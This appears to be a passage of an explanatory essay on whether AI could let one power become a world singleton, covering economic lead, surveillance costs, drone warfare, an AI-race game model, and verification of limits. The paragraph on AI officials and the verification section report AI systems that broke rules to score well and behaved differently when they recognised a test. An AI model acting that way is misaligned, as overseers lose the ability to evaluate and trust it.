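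The strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For instance, an American AI might show a German company how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought thinks a bloc of allies might impose such a ban to outgrow authoritarian countries, and that a small group that had seized power in a coup might impose one too.

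A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, which may be too slow for followers to keep up. If output doubles every 25 years, a country seven months behind is less than 2 per cent poorer than the leader. With the same lag, the leader is 1.5 times as rich as the follower if output doubles every year, and 128 times as rich if it doubles every month. Copying therefore keeps followers from falling far behind only while growth stays fairly slow or copying speeds up with it.

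A single company would find it much harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of factories and robots, while everyone else has $400 trillion. The company would overtake everyone else in nine months if its capital doubled every month, but it would need almost nine years if its capital doubled every year, which would give its rivals and its government plenty of time to react.

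Whether a lead lasts depends largely on whether AI is self-reinforcing, with each improvement speeding up the next. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, simulated 4,000 contests between a leader and a follower. In about a fifth of them, the two converged again. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster. Technology was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of those extreme cases. But nobody knows how strong this effect would be, so Sytsma sampled its strength uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. The positive values, which make up five eighths of that range, assume some self-reinforcement. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what a lasting lead depends on than of how likely one is. They also suggest that followers should act early. Once the gap was fivefold, even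 strong countermeasures prevented the extreme outcome in only 12 per cent of cases with self-reinforcing technology, compared with 93 per cent of cases without it.

Even a country with 98 per cent of world output would not automatically be a singleton. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can demand. To become a singleton, the dominant country would have to use its wealth to disarm other countries, and they might fight before it could.

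### Watching and governing at any distance

For most of history, distant officials knew more than their rulers and could use this to serve themselves. AI could help rulers learn what those officials know and monitor what they do. Surveillance used to take many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, watching the world's 8.2 billion people would take about 45 million officers, who would also need to be monitored.

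A computer could do the reading far more cheaply. If everyone speaks about 15,000 words a day, the world produces roughly 160 trillion tokens a day, the word fragments that language models process. At ten cents per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about $6 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the American military budget. Recording the words would cost much more. Bostrom's figure of $140 per person for a complete system comes to about $1.1 trillion a year worldwide, which a world government could still afford.

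The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* expects strong states to move toward scanning people's messages and reading habits for signs of discontent before anyone acts on it, linking every resident to a detailed profile, and replacing much of their bureaucracy with AI.

AI that reads reports removes the limit on how much information a government can process, but it does not make the information true. A factory manager who knows how the software measures output can produce misleading figures, as Soviet managers did under central planning. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would accuse 8 million people worldwide each year, and the government would need reliable local people or machines to investigate them.

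AI officials would have no relatives to enrich, but they could still be disloyal. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to score well, and others that changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. A government might have as much trouble learning an AI official's goals as Persian kings had learning those of their satraps. Outsiders can also manipulate AI systems with cleverly chosen inputs. If every province used the same AI, a rebel who learned to fool one copy could fool the others in the same way.

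### Small states and armed groups

AI also helps people resist a central government. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck bombers as far away as Siberia with drones it had smuggled into Russia in cargo trucks. Twelve days later Israel launched drones from inside Iran and knocked out radars and missile sites. The New Atlantis argues that such weapons remove the protection that a large territory used to give, and that rebels and terrorists will have them too. Weak states might then lose control of some regions to companies or warlords, much as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed large parts of North America for the British Empire. Strong states would survive by tightening control at home. The world would have fewer effective states, but no single authority.

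States with skilled intelligence services carried out both attacks, so the attacks are weak evidence of what a rebel group could do alone. Destroying a radar is also much easier than governing a province. But a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats, and cheap weapons that can strike from anywhere would make this harder.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, spread expertise as well as weapons. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A small country could use them to get engineering, legal and medical advice that it could not afford before. AI might also affect borders by making governments cheaper to run. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, voters choose about √(g/2K) countries, where g is people's dislike of sharing a government and K is the cost of running one. If AI halved K, the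 number of countries would rise by 41 per cent, and if it cut K by three quarters, the number would double. But AI might also reduce g by helping one government tailor its services to each region. If g and K fell in the same proportion, the number of countries would stay the same.

Independence on these terms could be fragile. Running a model takes chips and electricity, and Segal points out that technology companies could cut off weaker states' access to computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. A country whose hospitals and tax office relied on foreign AI would be formally sovereign but have little independence in practice. *AI World Order* (2025) predicts that AI will centralise and decentralise power at the same time, with large technology companies and armed groups gaining power at the expense of states.

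### An agreement among frightened powers

Fear of AI could lead rivals to accept a common authority, which fear of nuclear weapons failed to do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a halt to superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. A simplified version of their model has two equally capable rivals. Winning the race safely is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk that AI escapes control, in which case both sides lose C. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of winning safely later. The table gives the average result for one state.

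| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing too is better when C is greater than 0.35 / 0.15, or about 2.3. A mutual halt can therefore last if both governments think losing control would be at least 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good. But if the rival races, racing is always better in this version, so each side has to trust the other to stop. Sharing the benefits would lower the threshold for C to about 1.3 if the loser received 30 per cent of what the winner got.

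Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models therefore makes it harder for the two countries to agree to stop racing, although it also makes either country less able to dominate the other.

So far governments have agreed on principles without giving anyone the power to enforce them. In 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration on AI.

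On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As described, the compact would be an agreement among sovereign states and would not create a new authority above them.

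American resistance is a major obstacle even to that. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In early November 2026, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so American policies meant to win such a race could push China into one.

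Forethought suggests that if the first AGI project is likely to become a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under temporary terms. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would need a share of the benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty, or they might steal the AI or attack it.

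### What verification would require

An agreement to limit AI would need inspectors who could detect a violation early enough for others to respond. Hardware is the easiest to check. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and a few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, many of them in Taiwan. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, count the chips in declared data centres, and look for secret data centres by their power use and heat.

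Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or run an ordinary chatbot. Developers could keep detailed records of every large training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched. The inspectors would have to do this without exposing trade or military secrets, or governments would refuse to let them in.

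Any limit on computing power would soon be out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls to a third every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, which are far easier to hide. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit or test the models directly. Direct tests are unreliable because measures of AI capability are imprecise and some models can detect when they are being tested. A government could also avoid training altogether by stealing a copy of a finished model, whereas the uranium that Baruch's inspectors would have looked for in 1946 cannot be copied.

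Inspectors can only report violations, so someone else would have to stop them. If enforcement were left to member states, a great power could ignore their demands, as great powers have ignored the UN Security Council. An international body that could shut down any country's data centres by force, and that no country could leave, would have much of the power of a singleton, at least over AI.

### Control within the leading state

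Private companies own the best American AI models, though people who talk of an American lead treat the United States as a single actor. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year. The companies also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them do.

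A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far apart an AI company and its government can be. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, even while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. An appeals court upheld the designation in September (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), and its majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. The designation punishes Anthropic but does not give the government control of its models.

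Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, although companies and the state do not always want the same things. The party's authority should make a Chinese lead in AI easier for the government to use, but it would not settle whether the party, the army or the engineers controlled an AI much more capable than any of them.

A country could gain a decisive lead over all others and then split over who controlled its AI. Forethought warns that a privately developed AGI would by default obey the company's chief executive or governing body, so a few people could end up with more power than their government. If the government and the company each controlled part of the system, the world might have one dominant country but no single decision-maker at the highest level, and so no singleton.

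### Observations that would favour each outcome

| Outcome | What would make it more likely |
|---|---|
| One power gains a decisive lead | Rivals fall more than 14 months behind and the gap keeps growing; the leader can track every enemy submarine and mobile launcher; nuclear-armed states give way on matters they once would have fought over |
| One economy outgrows the rest | A country or closed bloc passes half of world output, its output doubles in two years or less, and it stops others from copying its AI and robots |
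| Powers agree on a common authority | The United States and China let foreign inspectors into their data centres; one of them stops a training run because an international body orders it to |
| Several powers remain | Rivals stay within a few months of one another; copied or stolen models quickly match the originals; defences keep pace with new weapons |
| Power fragments further | Open models stay close to the best closed ones; armed groups use AI to hold territory as well as attack it; regions that secede can defend and govern themselves cheaply |

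Some events would be harder to interpret. An American government takeover of a leading AI company would settle who controlled that company's AI, but it might also lead China to speed up its own programme or sabotage the American one. Better surveillance at home would make a government more secure without giving it any power over other countries. A sudden change in the gap between American and Chinese models would mean little if the test used to measure it had also changed, as it did in October 2026.
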